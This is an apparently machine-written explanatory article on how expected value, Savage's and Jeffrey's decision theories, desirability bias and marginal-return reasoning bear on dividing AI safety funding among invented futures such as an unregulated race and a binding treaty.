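# Allocating safety resources when the goodness and the likelihood of outcomes diverge

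## What does it mean for the goodness and the likelihood of an outcome to come apart?

Allocating safety resources means dividing limited money, working time and political attention among efforts to make the future safer. Anyone who does this judges how likely each outcome is and how good it would be. The future a person thinks most likely is often not the one she would choose, and her effort may not be able to change either. This problem arises wherever people plan against large and uncertain harms. Most of the cases below come from work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), where funding has grown quickly.

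Decision theory, the study of how to choose well, has a standard way of combining judgements about how good an outcome is and how likely it is.

### Future, probability, value

A *future*, or scenario, is one of several mutually exclusive ways in which things could turn out. *Probability* is how likely a person judges a future to be, from 0 (it will certainly not happen) to 1 (it certainly will). If the list of futures leaves no gaps, their probabilities add up to 1. *Value*, or desirability, is how good a future would be if it came about, on a stated scale. The "if" matters, because a person can think a future splendid and also think that it will never arrive. *Expected value* is the sum, over all futures, of probability times value:

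EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Expected value is an average in which likelier outcomes count for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates it with the choice of whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella is a nuisance but keeps the walker dry, so walking with it has a value of 5 in any weather. Walking without it has a value of 10 if the sky stays clear and 0 if it rains. The expected value is therefore 5 with the umbrella and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 without it, so taking the umbrella is the better choice.

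If the three outcomes keep their order but are valued at 8 for dry without the umbrella, 4 for dry with it, and 2 for wet, the advice reverses, because taking the umbrella yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. Multiplying value by probability therefore requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, as well as how they rank.

Decision theorists disagree about what the numbers stand for. Some have taken value (they usually say "utility") to be pleasure, most now take it to be a measure of preference, and the philosopher John Broome takes it to be objective betterness. Probability can be a person's confidence, the confidence her evidence warrants, or an objective chance. The formula works the same way under every reading. Here probability is a person's judgement, and value is how good the future would be overall, not what the person would gain from it. Not everyone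 accepts the formula. A companion entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes it as the prevailing theory and lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that can't be compared on a common scale, probabilities that can't be expressed as a single number, and aversion to risk.

### What counts as a safety resource

A safety resource is anything scarce that people can use to make bad futures less likely or less bad, or good futures more likely or better. Money is the easiest to count. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a public digest whose figures are often best guesses, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), by far the largest funder in the field, gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026. According to the same digest, funding from Longview Philanthropy,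 which mainly advises major donors, is expected to rise from $60 million to $350 million.

Researchers' time is scarcer than those sums suggest. The *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers, 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work, up from 400 in total in 2022. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) roughly estimated staffing at the AI companies and concluded that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

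Political attention is the time and willingness that legislators, officials and voters have for a subject. It is limited, though nobody tracks it. A ministry that spends a year negotiating one rule has less time for the next. These resources are not freely interchangeable. A donor can double a budget within a year, but training an experienced researcher takes longer. The example below ignores these differences and measures all the resources in "units of effort".

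### A funder and three futures

A funder has 100 units of effort to allocate and sees three ways AI development could go. In an unregulated race, companies and governments compete to build the most powerful systems without binding rules. Under patchy regulation, some countries impose rules on some developers. Under a binding treaty, the major powers agree to limits and enforce them. She rates futures from 0, for one with nothing worth having, to 100, for the best she considers feasible.

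| Future | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unregulated AI race | 0.60 | 10 | 6 |
| Patchy regulation | 0.30 | 40 | 12 |
| Binding treaty | 0.10 | 90 | 9 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 27 |

These numbers are inventions. They keep the arithmetic easy and estimate nothing about the world.

A different future ranks first in each column. The race is the most probable, the treaty is the most valuable, and patchy regulation has the highest product of probability and value. The race has a 60 percent probability but contributes only 6 of the 27 points of expected value, while the treaty contributes 9 points with a 10 percent probability.

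The order of the last column depends on where the funder sets zero, which is one reason not to read it as a list of priorities. The theory ranks *acts*, such as taking an umbrella, rather than futures, and it treats the zero of the value scale as a convention, like zero on the Celsius scale. The funder can therefore move her zero without changing her opinions. Suppose she moves it up by 20 points, so that the race scores −10, patchy regulation 20 and the treaty 70. The products become −6, 6 and 7, and the treaty leads. If she instead adds 30 points to every original value, the products are 24, 21 and 12, and the race leads.

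Moving the zero does not change the comparison between two acts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The probabilities add up to 1 whichever act the funder chooses, so the move adds the same amount to both totals and leaves their difference unchanged. Once the funder has fixed a zero and kept to it, the last column shows how much each future contributes to the total, but not what a unit of effort would achieve, which is required for any allocation rule.

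### Two opposite errors

A planner who considers only how likely outcomes are, or only how good they are, can go wrong. One mistake is to plan only for the likely outcome, treating the race as *the* future and ignoring the other two. Likelihood is a good guide to what to believe, but it isn't enough to decide what to do, because being wrong in one direction can be much worse than being wrong in the other. In *Logic*, a textbook of 1662, the French theologians Arnauld and Nicole advise readers to accept the most probable account of a doubtful fact. If 999 contracts in a thousand carry their true date, and nothing looks odd about this one, we should believe its date. But a walker who thinks rain unlikely may still sensibly take an umbrella if a soaking would be bad enough.

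She can also plan only for what she hopes for, and spend everything on the treaty as though it were certain, when it has a one in ten chance of happening. Arnauld and Nicole complain that people look at the size of the advantage they want or the harm they dread and forget to ask how probable it is. Their examples are people who buy lottery tickets and a princess who, after hearing of people crushed by a falling roof, refused to enter any house until its roof had been inspected. Planning only for the worst future, as the princess did, ignores probability just as much as planning only for the best.

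Their remedy amounts to expected value, though they don't use the term. Ten players stake one crown each and the winner takes the pot. Each player could win nine crowns or lose one, but is nine times likelier to lose than to win, so the game is fair (0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0). A lottery whose organiser keeps a tenth of the fund is unfair because players lose a tenth of their stakes on average.

### Three kinds of divergence

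In the funder's table, the futures she expects differ from the ones she would welcome. Futures studies, the academic field that examines how people think about the future, has separate terms for the two. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, distinguishes probable futures, which people think are likely to happen, usually because of current trends, from preferable futures, which they think *ought* to happen. *AI 2027*, a published forecast, differs from *AI 2040*, a published recommendation, in the same way. In Voros's account, preferable futures range from a continuation of present trends to things most people would call preposterous. What counts as probable or preferable is a judgement people make today, and it can change. The 1969 Moon landing started as "preposterous" and passed through most of his categories before it happened.

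Researchers can measure how far judgements of likelihood and value diverge in practice. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 people in Germany about 71 short statements on what AI will do or be within ten years. Each person rated 15 statements for likelihood and value on six-point scales, which the researchers converted to run from −100 to +100. Across the 71 statements, average likelihood and average value had a correlation of 0.054, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so knowing that the public expected something gave almost no clue to whether they wanted it. Respondents rated misuse of AI by criminals as likely and bad (+67.7 for likelihood, −66.1 for value), and AI that always remains subordinate to people at work as slightly unlikely and slightly good (−4.7 and +6.6). These scores are not probabilities, since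 zero marks only the middle of the scale, and a different set of statements might have produced a different correlation.

Goodness and likelihood also diverge when effort can change one but not the other. An umbrella makes a rainy walk less bad without making rain less likely. Similarly, the funder might pay for safety methods that competing companies would adopt even in the middle of a race. If that raised the value of the race from 10 to 20, the three probabilities would not change and the expected total would rise from 27 to 33. Or she might campaign for the treaty. If that moved 0.05 of probability from the race to the treaty, the three values would not change and the total would rise from 27 to 31. The original table does not show how much effort either change would take. Sometimes effort changes neither goodness nor likelihood. Arnauld and Nicole tell people who panic at thunder that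 lightning kills hardly one person in two million, and that their fear does nothing to keep it away.

The remaining kind of divergence lies between people, who may agree about one factor and dispute the other. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, set the German ratings beside those of 119 academic AI experts who had answered the same questions. Three of the 71 statements show the possibilities:

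| "In 10 years, AI …" | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Value, experts | Value, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is ahead of humans in its abilities | +25.0 | +29.5 | +24.6 | −14.6 |
| leads to personal loneliness | −21.6 | +25.9 | −47.9 | −43.5 |
| divides society | +43.8 | +42.4 | −78.1 | −40.1 |

The two groups think it about equally likely that AI will overtake human abilities, but they disagree about whether that would be good, and a better forecast would not resolve that disagreement. They feel much the same about loneliness but disagree about whether it will happen, which evidence could in principle settle. Both groups expect a divided society and neither wants one, though the experts rate it much worse than the other group does.

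The expert figures need some caution. The researchers wrote to about 450 people, partly through their own contacts, and 77 of the 119 who remained in the sample came from Germany. Each expert rated 15 statements, which gives about 25 ratings per statement, so a difference of a few points means little. The gaps of 39 points over the value of superior abilities and 47.5 points over the likelihood of loneliness are harder to attribute to chance. Across all the statements, the average ratings of experts and the public agreed fairly closely, and more on how good each outcome would be (a correlation of 0.855) than on how likely it was (0.734).

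## Can judgements of likelihood be kept separate from judgements of goodness?

The funder's table has separate columns for probability and value, as though she could judge each independently. An observer who sees only her choices can't work out both columns without assuming something about her values. Asking her directly avoids that problem, but her hopes and fears may bias her answers.

### Savage's derivation

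The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic account of the separation in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He divided a decision into states, outcomes and acts. States are the ways the world might be that the chooser cannot control. Outcomes are what she cares about, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. Beliefs concern states and desires concern outcomes. Savage proved that if a person's preferences among acts satisfy six axioms, there is a single probability P over states, and a utility u over outcomes, such that she always prefers the act with the higher value of

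U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s. Only the zero and the unit of u remain a matter of convention.

The funder's probabilities come from her choices between bets. Suppose she can bet on the AI race happening or on drawing a red ball from an urn of 100, with the same prize for either. If she is indifferent between the two bets when 60 of the balls are red, her probability for the race is 0.60. Her utilities then come from her choices between gambles with known chances. She valued the race at 10, patchy regulation at 40 and the treaty at 90, so she should be indifferent between patchy regulation for certain and a gamble with a 0.375 chance of the treaty and a 0.625 chance of the race (0.375 × 90 + 0.625 × 10 = 40).

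Two of the six axioms do the most to keep belief and desire separate. One, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls State Neutrality, requires a person who prefers one outcome to another to prefer it in every state she thinks possible. The other, P4, requires that the size of a prize not affect which event she prefers to bet on. If she would bet on the race rather than the treaty for ten dollars, she must do the same for a thousand. The remaining axioms require her to rank all acts consistently, to ignore states in which two acts have the same result when comparing them, to prefer at least one outcome to another, and to regard the world as divisible into events of very small probability.

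State Neutrality looks false, since lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one. Savage's defenders reply that the outcome should be described more finely, as "lemonade in hot weather". But the theory requires preferences over every pairing of states with outcomes, so the chooser must rank an act that gives her lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a tension inside the theory, because the finer descriptions that make State Neutrality plausible also make many of the acts nonsensical.

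The axiom about ignoring states in which the acts have the same result is reasonable only if the funder's acts don't change the probabilities of the states. A smoker deciding whether to quit therefore can't use "how long I live" as a state, and a funder who campaigns for a treaty can't use "there is a treaty". She would have to define the states differently, perhaps by how open the major powers are to persuasion.

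### Different beliefs behind the same choices

Suppose there are only two possible states, a race and a treaty, and the prize is ten extra trained safety researchers. The funder is indifferent between a contract that delivers the researchers only if there is a race and one that delivers them only if there is a treaty. Savage's method therefore assigns each state a probability of 0.5. But she might think a race is much more likely and still be indifferent, because she expects researchers to achieve four times as much under a treaty, where developers would have to act on their findings.

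| | Race | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, first reading | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of the prize, first reading | u | u |
| Product | 0.5u | 0.5u |
| Probability, second reading | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value of the prize, second reading | 0.625u | 2.5u |
| Product | 0.5u | 0.5u |

We can replace a person's probabilities P with any other probabilities P′ that are positive wherever P is positive, and multiply the utilities in each state by P/P′, without changing the expected value of any act. This holds for any prize and any number of states, so the person's choices among acts can't show which probabilities and utilities are really theirs.

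State Neutrality does not prevent this, because multiplying all the utilities in a state by a positive number does not change their order. The funder therefore satisfies Savage's axioms on either reading. Savage's probability is unique only because the utility function u in his formula does not depend on the state, which amounts to stipulating that a given prize is worth the same in every state. If the funder ranked the outcomes differently in different states, we could not even make that stipulation.

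Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane illustrate this with currencies in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). In a simplified version, a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 150 yen, and a person is indifferent between receiving a dollar in the first case and receiving one in the second. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases infers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. An observer who assumes this of a yen instead infers 0.6 and 0.4 from the same preferences, because a dollar is then worth 1.5 times as much to her in the second case.

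One way to separate the two is to ask about a hypothetical case. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, 1983) adds to the usual axioms a requirement that a person's actual preferences be consistent with those she would have under a hypothetical probability distribution. For the funder, we would stipulate the chances of race and treaty and vary them until she is indifferent between the two contracts. If that happens at 0.8 and 0.2, the researchers must be worth four times as much to her under a treaty as in a race. Since she is also indifferent in real life, 0.8 and 0.2 must be her real probabilities. On the first reading, she would have been indifferent at 0.5 and 0.5.

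*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) argues that the 1983 system depends on an arbitrary auxiliary probability and so doesn't guarantee a unique answer, but that Karni and Schmeidler's axiom system does guarantee one. Karni and Schmeidler set out their approach in a working paper, *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980), and a 2016 note with the same title generalises it. The note assumes that the decision maker has one set of preferences over acts and another over lotteries whose prizes are pairs of a state and an outcome, and it requires the two sets to agree within each state. All these methods need information that ordinary choices among acts don't supply, so in practice someone has to ask for it.

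### Jeffrey's theory

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed the division between states and outcomes in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory a person has a probability and a desirability for every proposition, including propositions about what she will do. If a proposition A can come true in several mutually exclusive ways A₁, A₂ and so on, then

D(A) = Σ D(Aᵢ) × P(Aᵢ | A)

where P(Aᵢ | A) is the probability of Aᵢ given A. This suits the funder, whose table already attaches both numbers to the same futures. It also lets her acts change the probabilities. If she campaigns for the treaty, she uses the probability of a treaty given the campaign.

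The price is that her preferences now determine even less about her beliefs. The mathematician Ethan Bolker showed that if P and D represent a set of preferences, so do

P′ = P(cD + d) and D′ = (aD + b)/(cD + d)

for suitable constants a, b, c and d. To see why, write W for the product P × D. The transformation then becomes P′ = cW + dP and W′ = aW + bP, so it just mixes probability with the product. Both P and W add up when mutually exclusive futures are joined by "or", so the mixtures do too, and Jeffrey's equation still holds.

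The constants must meet three conditions. First, cD + d must be positive for every proposition she thinks possible, or P′ would give some possible futures zero or negative probability. Second, cD + d must equal 1 for the proposition certain to be true, so that the probabilities in P′ add up to 1. Third, ad − bc must be positive, which makes D′ rise whenever D rises and so preserves her ranking. The forum post *Probability is Real and Value is Complex* describes the same freedom geometrically, with rotations of two-dimensional vectors.

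The funder's example shows how much this can change. If we set the zero of her scale at her expected value of 27, the race has a value of −17, patchy regulation 13 and the treaty 63. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.04 and d = 1.

| What she might learn | P | D | P′ | D′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 0.100 | 63.0 | 0.352 | 17.9 |
| Patchy regulation or treaty | 0.400 | 25.5 | 0.808 | 12.6 |
| Patchy regulation | 0.300 | 13.0 | 0.456 | 8.6 |
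| Any of the three | 1.000 | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.0 |
| Race or treaty | 0.700 | −5.6 | 0.544 | −7.2 |
| Race or patchy regulation | 0.900 | −7.0 | 0.648 | −9.7 |
| Race | 0.600 | −17.0 | 0.192 | −53.1 |

The rows run from the best news to the worst under both D and D′, but the race is the most probable future under P and the least probable under P′. Someone who thinks the race likely and fairly bad has the same preferences as someone who thinks it unlikely and terrible.

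In this example, c must stay below 1/17 to keep the probability of the race above zero. If her values had no upper or lower bound, only c = 0 would work, and her preferences would fix the probabilities. Joyce (2000) argues in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* that rational preferences are never unbounded, which would make non-uniqueness the normal case. Bolker gives the general condition in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, in terms of a space of measures. The space has either one dimension, in which case the probability is unique, or two, in which case these transformations apply.

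Economists who want to infer beliefs from behaviour find this unwelcome. Joyce thinks they are wrong to want this, because a Buddhist who had extinguished every desire could still think some events unlikely and regard one thing as evidence for another. He also doubts that Savage does any better. Savage's uniqueness result depends on finding equally desirable prizes to attach to any two events, and there may be no plausible prizes when the events are at opposite ends of a person's preferences. Joyce's own solution is to add axioms that govern belief directly, so that beliefs don't have to be derived from preferences alone. Richard Bradley instead gets a unique probability by letting people have preferences over "if … then" propositions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

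Jeffrey's theory also raises a doubt about the value column. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) discusses the objection that a person's preference about *anything* depends on probabilities. Savage's example of an outcome was a refreshing swim with friends, but how good the swim is depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp and drown. Similarly, suppose a treaty that holds is worth 98, one that collapses is worth 18, and the funder gets her value of 90 by giving the treaty a 0.9 chance of holding. If she lowers the chance to 0.5, the treaty's value falls to 58, though she hasn't changed her mind about what is good. Broome considers the objection strong but not necessarily conclusive, because complete possible worlds, with every detail settled, might have values that depend on no further probabilities. Nobody plans with complete worlds,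 so in practice the separation is a matter of degree, and the funder can improve it by splitting any future whose value depends heavily on something she is unsure of.

### What the products leave out

If the products of likelihood and goodness settle every choice, the funder doesn't need to separate the two factors for some kinds of learning. If she observes something that is three times as likely in a race as under a treaty, the race's product triples relative to the treaty's on either reading of her choices about researchers.

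But a good deal of evidence reaches a funder as a probability. Suppose a forecaster she trusts persuades her that the chance of a race is 0.9. She must then choose between a contract that provides ten researchers if there is a race and one that provides thirty if there is a treaty, where thirty are worth three times as much as ten. On the first reading, the race contract is worth more, at 0.9u compared with 0.3u. On the second, the treaty contract is worth more, at 0.75u compared with about 0.56u. Her earlier choices fitted both readings, but she can't use the forecast until she knows which one describes her.

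She also has to explain her judgement to others. A colleague who hears only that race and treaty count equally can't tell whether to bring her better forecasts or better arguments about what researchers would achieve. Groups have even more reason to keep likelihood and goodness separate. Broome proves, under strong assumptions, that a group's preferences can be both coherent and faithful to its members' unanimous preferences only if the members agree on probabilities. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1991) finds that compromise between two people is possible only under very restrictive conditions.

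### Hopes, fears and estimates

Choices alone won't separate the two judgements, so someone has to ask people for each one. People may not be able to keep one judgement from affecting their answer about the other. Psychologists call the tendency to think an outcome more likely because one wants it *desirability bias*.

*When Prophecy Bends* (Granberg and Brent, 1983) found that in surveys on American presidential elections from 1952 to 1980, people who expected their preferred candidate to win outnumbered those who expected him to lose by about four to one. This correlation doesn't show that people's preferences caused their expectations. Supporters of a candidate tend to know other supporters and hear about his strengths, so they also have different evidence from people who support his opponent.

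Judgements of likelihood can also influence judgements of goodness. Before the Bush–Gore election of 2000, Kay, Jimenez and Jost gave 288 people different information about who was likely to win. They reported in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons* (2002) that people with a stake in the result found a candidate's victory more desirable when it seemed more likely. Goodness and likelihood can also be correlated in fact, because people work for what they want and sometimes get it. A forecaster who gives a popular reform better odds than an unpopular one may therefore be right.

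To isolate the bias, an experimenter has to change how much people want an outcome while leaving their evidence alone. Krizan and Windschitl reviewed experiments of this kind in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007). The most consistent support came from one design, in which people know how many cards in a deck are marked, learn that drawing a marked card will win or lose them money, and predict whether the next card will be marked. They predict the card they want more often than the odds justify. Evidence that wishes change *estimated probabilities* was much weaker. In later experiments, Windschitl, Smith, Rose and Krizan (2010) found support for the explanation that people often judge the odds realistically, but favour the outcome they want when they have to guess.

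Bar-Hillel and Budescu had already had trouble finding the effect in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1995). In four experiments they showed people a two-coloured grid or a jar of beads and asked for the probability of drawing one colour. People gave no higher estimates when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. In another experiment, some people would win a prize if the Dow Jones average moved by more than 20 points in a week, and others would win if it didn't. The first group thought such a move no more likely than the second group did. Only a cash prize tied to one side of an invented contest produced a slight effect.

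These null results should reassure a funder only somewhat, because the evidence on how AI will develop is much more open to interpretation than beads in a jar. Wishful thinking appears most reliably when people are asked to guess an outcome, so a funder should ask for a probability instead. For example, "How likely is a treaty by 2035?" is a better question than "Will there be a treaty by 2035?"

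People can instead judge an outcome more likely because it is bad. In *Estimating the Probability of Negative Events*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) gave everyone the same objective information about the chances of an event, in an unambiguous visual display. People still judged a controllable event more likely when its consequences were extremely bad than when they were more neutral. The researchers suggest that people allow for the consequences of error, since underestimating the chance of a preventable disaster is usually worse than overestimating it. They don't conclude that dread itself distorts belief.

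Raising a probability estimate because the outcome would be bad may be sensible if the estimate is itself the decision. Suppose each point of underestimation does four times as much harm as a point of overestimation. A forecaster who is unsure of the true figure then does best to report one high enough that she thinks there is only a one in five chance that the truth lies above it. But raising the estimate is a mistake if the funder then multiplies it by the size of the loss, because that counts the badness twice. If her honest estimate of the probability of a disaster is 0.05 and the loss is 90, the expected loss is 4.5. If she has already doubled the probability because the disaster is so bad, the funder gets 9.

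Wishful thinking makes bad outcomes seem less likely, while their severity makes them seem more likely, so nobody can tell in advance whether a person's estimate of the likelihood of AI takeover is too high, too low or accurate. These experiments don't support a blanket correction, such as lowering every frightening forecast.

Feelings can also link judgements that ought to be separate. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson, 2000) examines why people who think a technology highly beneficial tend to think it low in risk, even though risk and benefit often rise together in the world. The paper proposes that people judge both from a general feeling of liking or dislike. In one study, time pressure strengthened the negative relation between judged risk and judged benefit, as one would expect if people were relying on a quick feeling.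 In another, people received information about either the risks or the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Information about one tended to change their judgements of the other.

The second study leaves room for doubt, because someone who hears that a technology works well may reasonably infer that its makers are competent and that it is safer. Asking about "risk" is also ambiguous, since the word covers both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Still, a funder should notice if her estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe drops while she reads a glowing account of AI in medicine.

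The case closest to the funder's is the Delphi panel, in which experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht (2011), in *Desirability Bias in Foresight*, found that panellists' probabilities correlated with how desirable they considered the developments, and proposed a way to adjust the results afterwards. However, a Delphi panel doesn't randomly assign its members' desires, and an expert who wants a technology may know more about it or be building it. An adjustment that removes the whole correlation would remove that knowledge along with the bias.

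Evidence on forecasts about AI has the same limitation. The near-zero correlation in the German survey by Brauner and colleagues suggests that the public as a whole did not simply expect what it wanted, but individuals could still have been biased. Comparing the public with experts helps a little. Experts were much keener on AI that surpasses human abilities but thought it no likelier, which would be surprising if people's wishes drove their forecasts. The two groups also disagreed about whether AI will make people lonely, and a difference in wishes can hardly explain this because they disliked the prospect about equally. However, these are only two comparisons between groups that differ in many other ways. A proper test would vary how much people want an AI outcome without changing what they know about it.

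### Keeping the judgements apart in practice

The simplest precaution is to ask about probability and value at different times. The question about probability should describe, in neutral words, an event that an outsider could check. "The United States and China ratify a treaty limiting the computing power used to train AI by the end of 2035" is better than "governance succeeds". The question about value should ask the respondent to suppose that the event has happened, so that they don't rate a future lower for being unlikely. The imaginary lotteries of Karni, Schmeidler and Vind also help, because they supply the probabilities and the respondent only has to think about the values.

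An organisation can go further and assign the two judgements to different people. Forecasters estimate the probabilities without learning which projects depend on them, and a second panel rates the futures without seeing the forecasts. This prevents forecasters from skewing an estimate to win a grant, but it can't prevent the leak that Broome describes. If the second panel has to rate "a treaty", its members will privately estimate how likely the treaty is to hold. The organisers therefore have to ask the panel to rate two separate outcomes, a treaty that holds and one that collapses.

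Scoring gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. The Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the forecast q and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster whose real probability is p expects a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q = p. If she believes 0.8 and says so, she expects 0.16, whereas if she says 0.5 she expects 0.25.

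But paying her by the score brings back Savage's difficulty, because the argument assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her whatever happens. Suppose she gives the race a probability of 0.8 but a dollar would be worth four times as much to her under a treaty. She then does best to minimise 0.8(1 − q)² + 4 × 0.2q², which means reporting 0.5 instead of 0.8. Someone who expects money to be worthless after an AI takeover does best to report a takeover probability of zero, whatever she believes. Rewarding her with reputation instead of money has the same defect, because correctly predicting a catastrophe can't improve her reputation if nobody survives it.

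Rewards for accuracy do not remove every bias. In a study reported in *Is Optimism Real?* (2012), Simmons and Massey offered American football fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of a single game. Even at $50, fans picked their favourite team far more often than neutral fans picked it.

A record of scored forecasts can still expose the bias if someone also recorded which events the forecaster wanted. If she gave the events she hoped for an average probability of 60 percent and only 45 percent of them happened, while her other forecasts were about right, her hopes are probably affecting her forecasts. This check works only for questions that resolve within a few years, so a funder has to judge her estimate of AI takeover partly by her record on smaller questions.

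## Where should the next unit of effort go?

Once the funder has a separate probability and value for each future, she can ask what her effort would change. She can't work this out from the product of probability and value, which ranked patchy regulation first.

### The marginal rule

Suppose a small action changes the probability of each future by Δpᵢ and its value by Δvᵢ. Future i then contributes

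(pᵢ + Δpᵢ)(vᵢ + Δvᵢ) = pᵢvᵢ + Δpᵢvᵢ + pᵢΔvᵢ + ΔpᵢΔvᵢ

If both changes are small, ΔpᵢΔvᵢ is much smaller than the other terms and we can drop it. Subtracting the original pᵢvᵢ and adding up over all the futures gives

ΔEV ≈ Σ (Δpᵢ × vᵢ + pᵢ × Δvᵢ)

The first term covers effort such as the treaty campaign, and the second covers effort that improves a future. The changes Δpᵢ add up to 0, so the funder's choice of zero point still makes no difference.

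Each kind of change has a name. *Leverage* is how much good a unit of effort does if a given future turns out to be the real one, and *movability* is how far a unit of effort changes the probability of an outcome. Here are some invented figures for the funder's first unit:

| Use of the first unit | Effect | Calculation | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve the race | Value rises from 10 to 12 | 0.60 × 2 | 1.2 |
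| Improve patchy regulation | Value rises from 40 to 43 | 0.30 × 3 | 0.9 |
| Campaign for the treaty | One percentage point moves from race to treaty | 0.01 × (90 − 10) | 0.8 |
| Improve the treaty | Value rises from 90 to 95 | 0.10 × 5 | 0.5 |

The first unit should go to the race, which has the lowest value of the three futures and the lowest product of value and likelihood. She would have the most leverage under the treaty, but she will probably never get to use it. The race leads campaigning for the treaty by only a small margin. The two would tie if a unit of campaigning raised the treaty's probability by 1.5 percentage points instead of one, and she is probably least sure of that figure, because nobody knows how hard a treaty is to get.

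### Dividing the budget

Returns diminish because people tend to do the easiest and most useful work first. If every later unit did as much good as the first, all 100 units should go to the race. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of effort adds about the same amount. If the first unit on a project yields w, the xth unit then yields w/x, and the total grows roughly as w × ln x. On the race, the second unit yields 0.6 and the third 0.4.

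In the best split, the last unit on every project yields the same amount. Otherwise the funder could gain by moving a unit from a project where it yields less to one where it yields more. If we call this common yield λ, then wᵢ/xᵢ = λ for every project, so xᵢ = wᵢ/λ. The xᵢ must add up to the budget B, so λ = Σw/B and

xᵢ = B × wᵢ / Σw

Each project gets a share of the budget proportional to the yield of its first unit. The four yields add up to 3.4, so the funder should spend about 35 units on improving the race, 26 on patchy regulation, 15 on the treaty's value and 24 on the campaign.

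The 15 units would lift the treaty from 90 to 106.6, above the 100 that the funder defined as the best feasible future, because a logarithmic curve has no upper limit. They would add 5 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/15), or about 16.6 points, but four units are enough to reach 100. If she divides the other 96 units in proportion to the remaining yields, the race gets 40, patchy regulation 30 and the campaign 26. Her expected total then rises by 12.8, from 27 to just under 40. Spending all 100 units on the race would add only 6.2.

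The formula also treats the probabilities as fixed while the campaign is changing them. The error is small here, because 26 units of campaigning move less than four percentage points of probability, and the terms we dropped come to about 0.06. But if the campaign could move 30 points from the race to the treaty, a first unit on the race would yield 0.30 × 2 = 0.6 and a first unit on the treaty's value would yield 0.40 × 5 = 2.0, which reverses their order. When effort can change probabilities that much, the funder has to compare whole plans, each with its own final probabilities and values.

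The usual argument for logarithmic returns comes from Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour*. It assumes that a field has many separate problems, that their difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude with about as many problems at each order, and that hard problems are no more useful to solve than easy ones. Solving all the problems of difficulty around 10 then takes ten times as much effort as solving those of difficulty around 1, and does the same amount of good. The returns curve looks similar whether researchers choose their problems perfectly or work on everything at once. In one example where they work on everything at once, with 100 problems each 5 percent harder than the one before, the return on the 1,000th unit of effort is about a quarter of the return on the 200th, compared with a fifth on a logarithmic curve.

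Cotton-Barratt excludes fields in which one discovery is worth far more than the next, and warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. Both exceptions could plausibly apply to AI safety, because a single solution might matter more than all the others together and the field is young.

A different curve can change the split a good deal. According to the forum post *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it modelled the returns of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, with a curve on which the xth unit yields w/x^0.375. If the last unit spent on each option is to yield the same amount, the shares must now be proportional to w^(1/0.375). Ignoring the ceiling on the treaty's value, the funder would spend 53 units on the race, 24 on patchy regulation, 5 on the treaty's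 value and 18 on the campaign. The more slowly returns diminish, the more she should concentrate her effort.

### When some projects should get nothing

Economists call an allocation a *corner solution* if at least one option gets nothing. Constant returns are the extreme case, because the best project then gets the whole budget. A small budget can also leave an option with nothing. With only four units and logarithmic returns, the funder should put two into the race, one into patchy regulation and one into the campaign. The treaty's value gets nothing, because the first unit spent on it would add less (0.5) than the second unit spent on the race (0.6).

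The best allocation also depends on other donors' spending, because a project's returns depend on the total effort it receives. If other donors have put 80 units into improving the race, the next unit there yields 1.2/81, or about 0.015. The funder does better to put nothing into the race, 4 units into the treaty's value, 51 into patchy regulation and 45 into the campaign. Her last unit in each of those three still yields about 0.018. A donor whose budget is tiny compared with the field's total spending barely changes these yields, so she can give everything to the project with the highest one.

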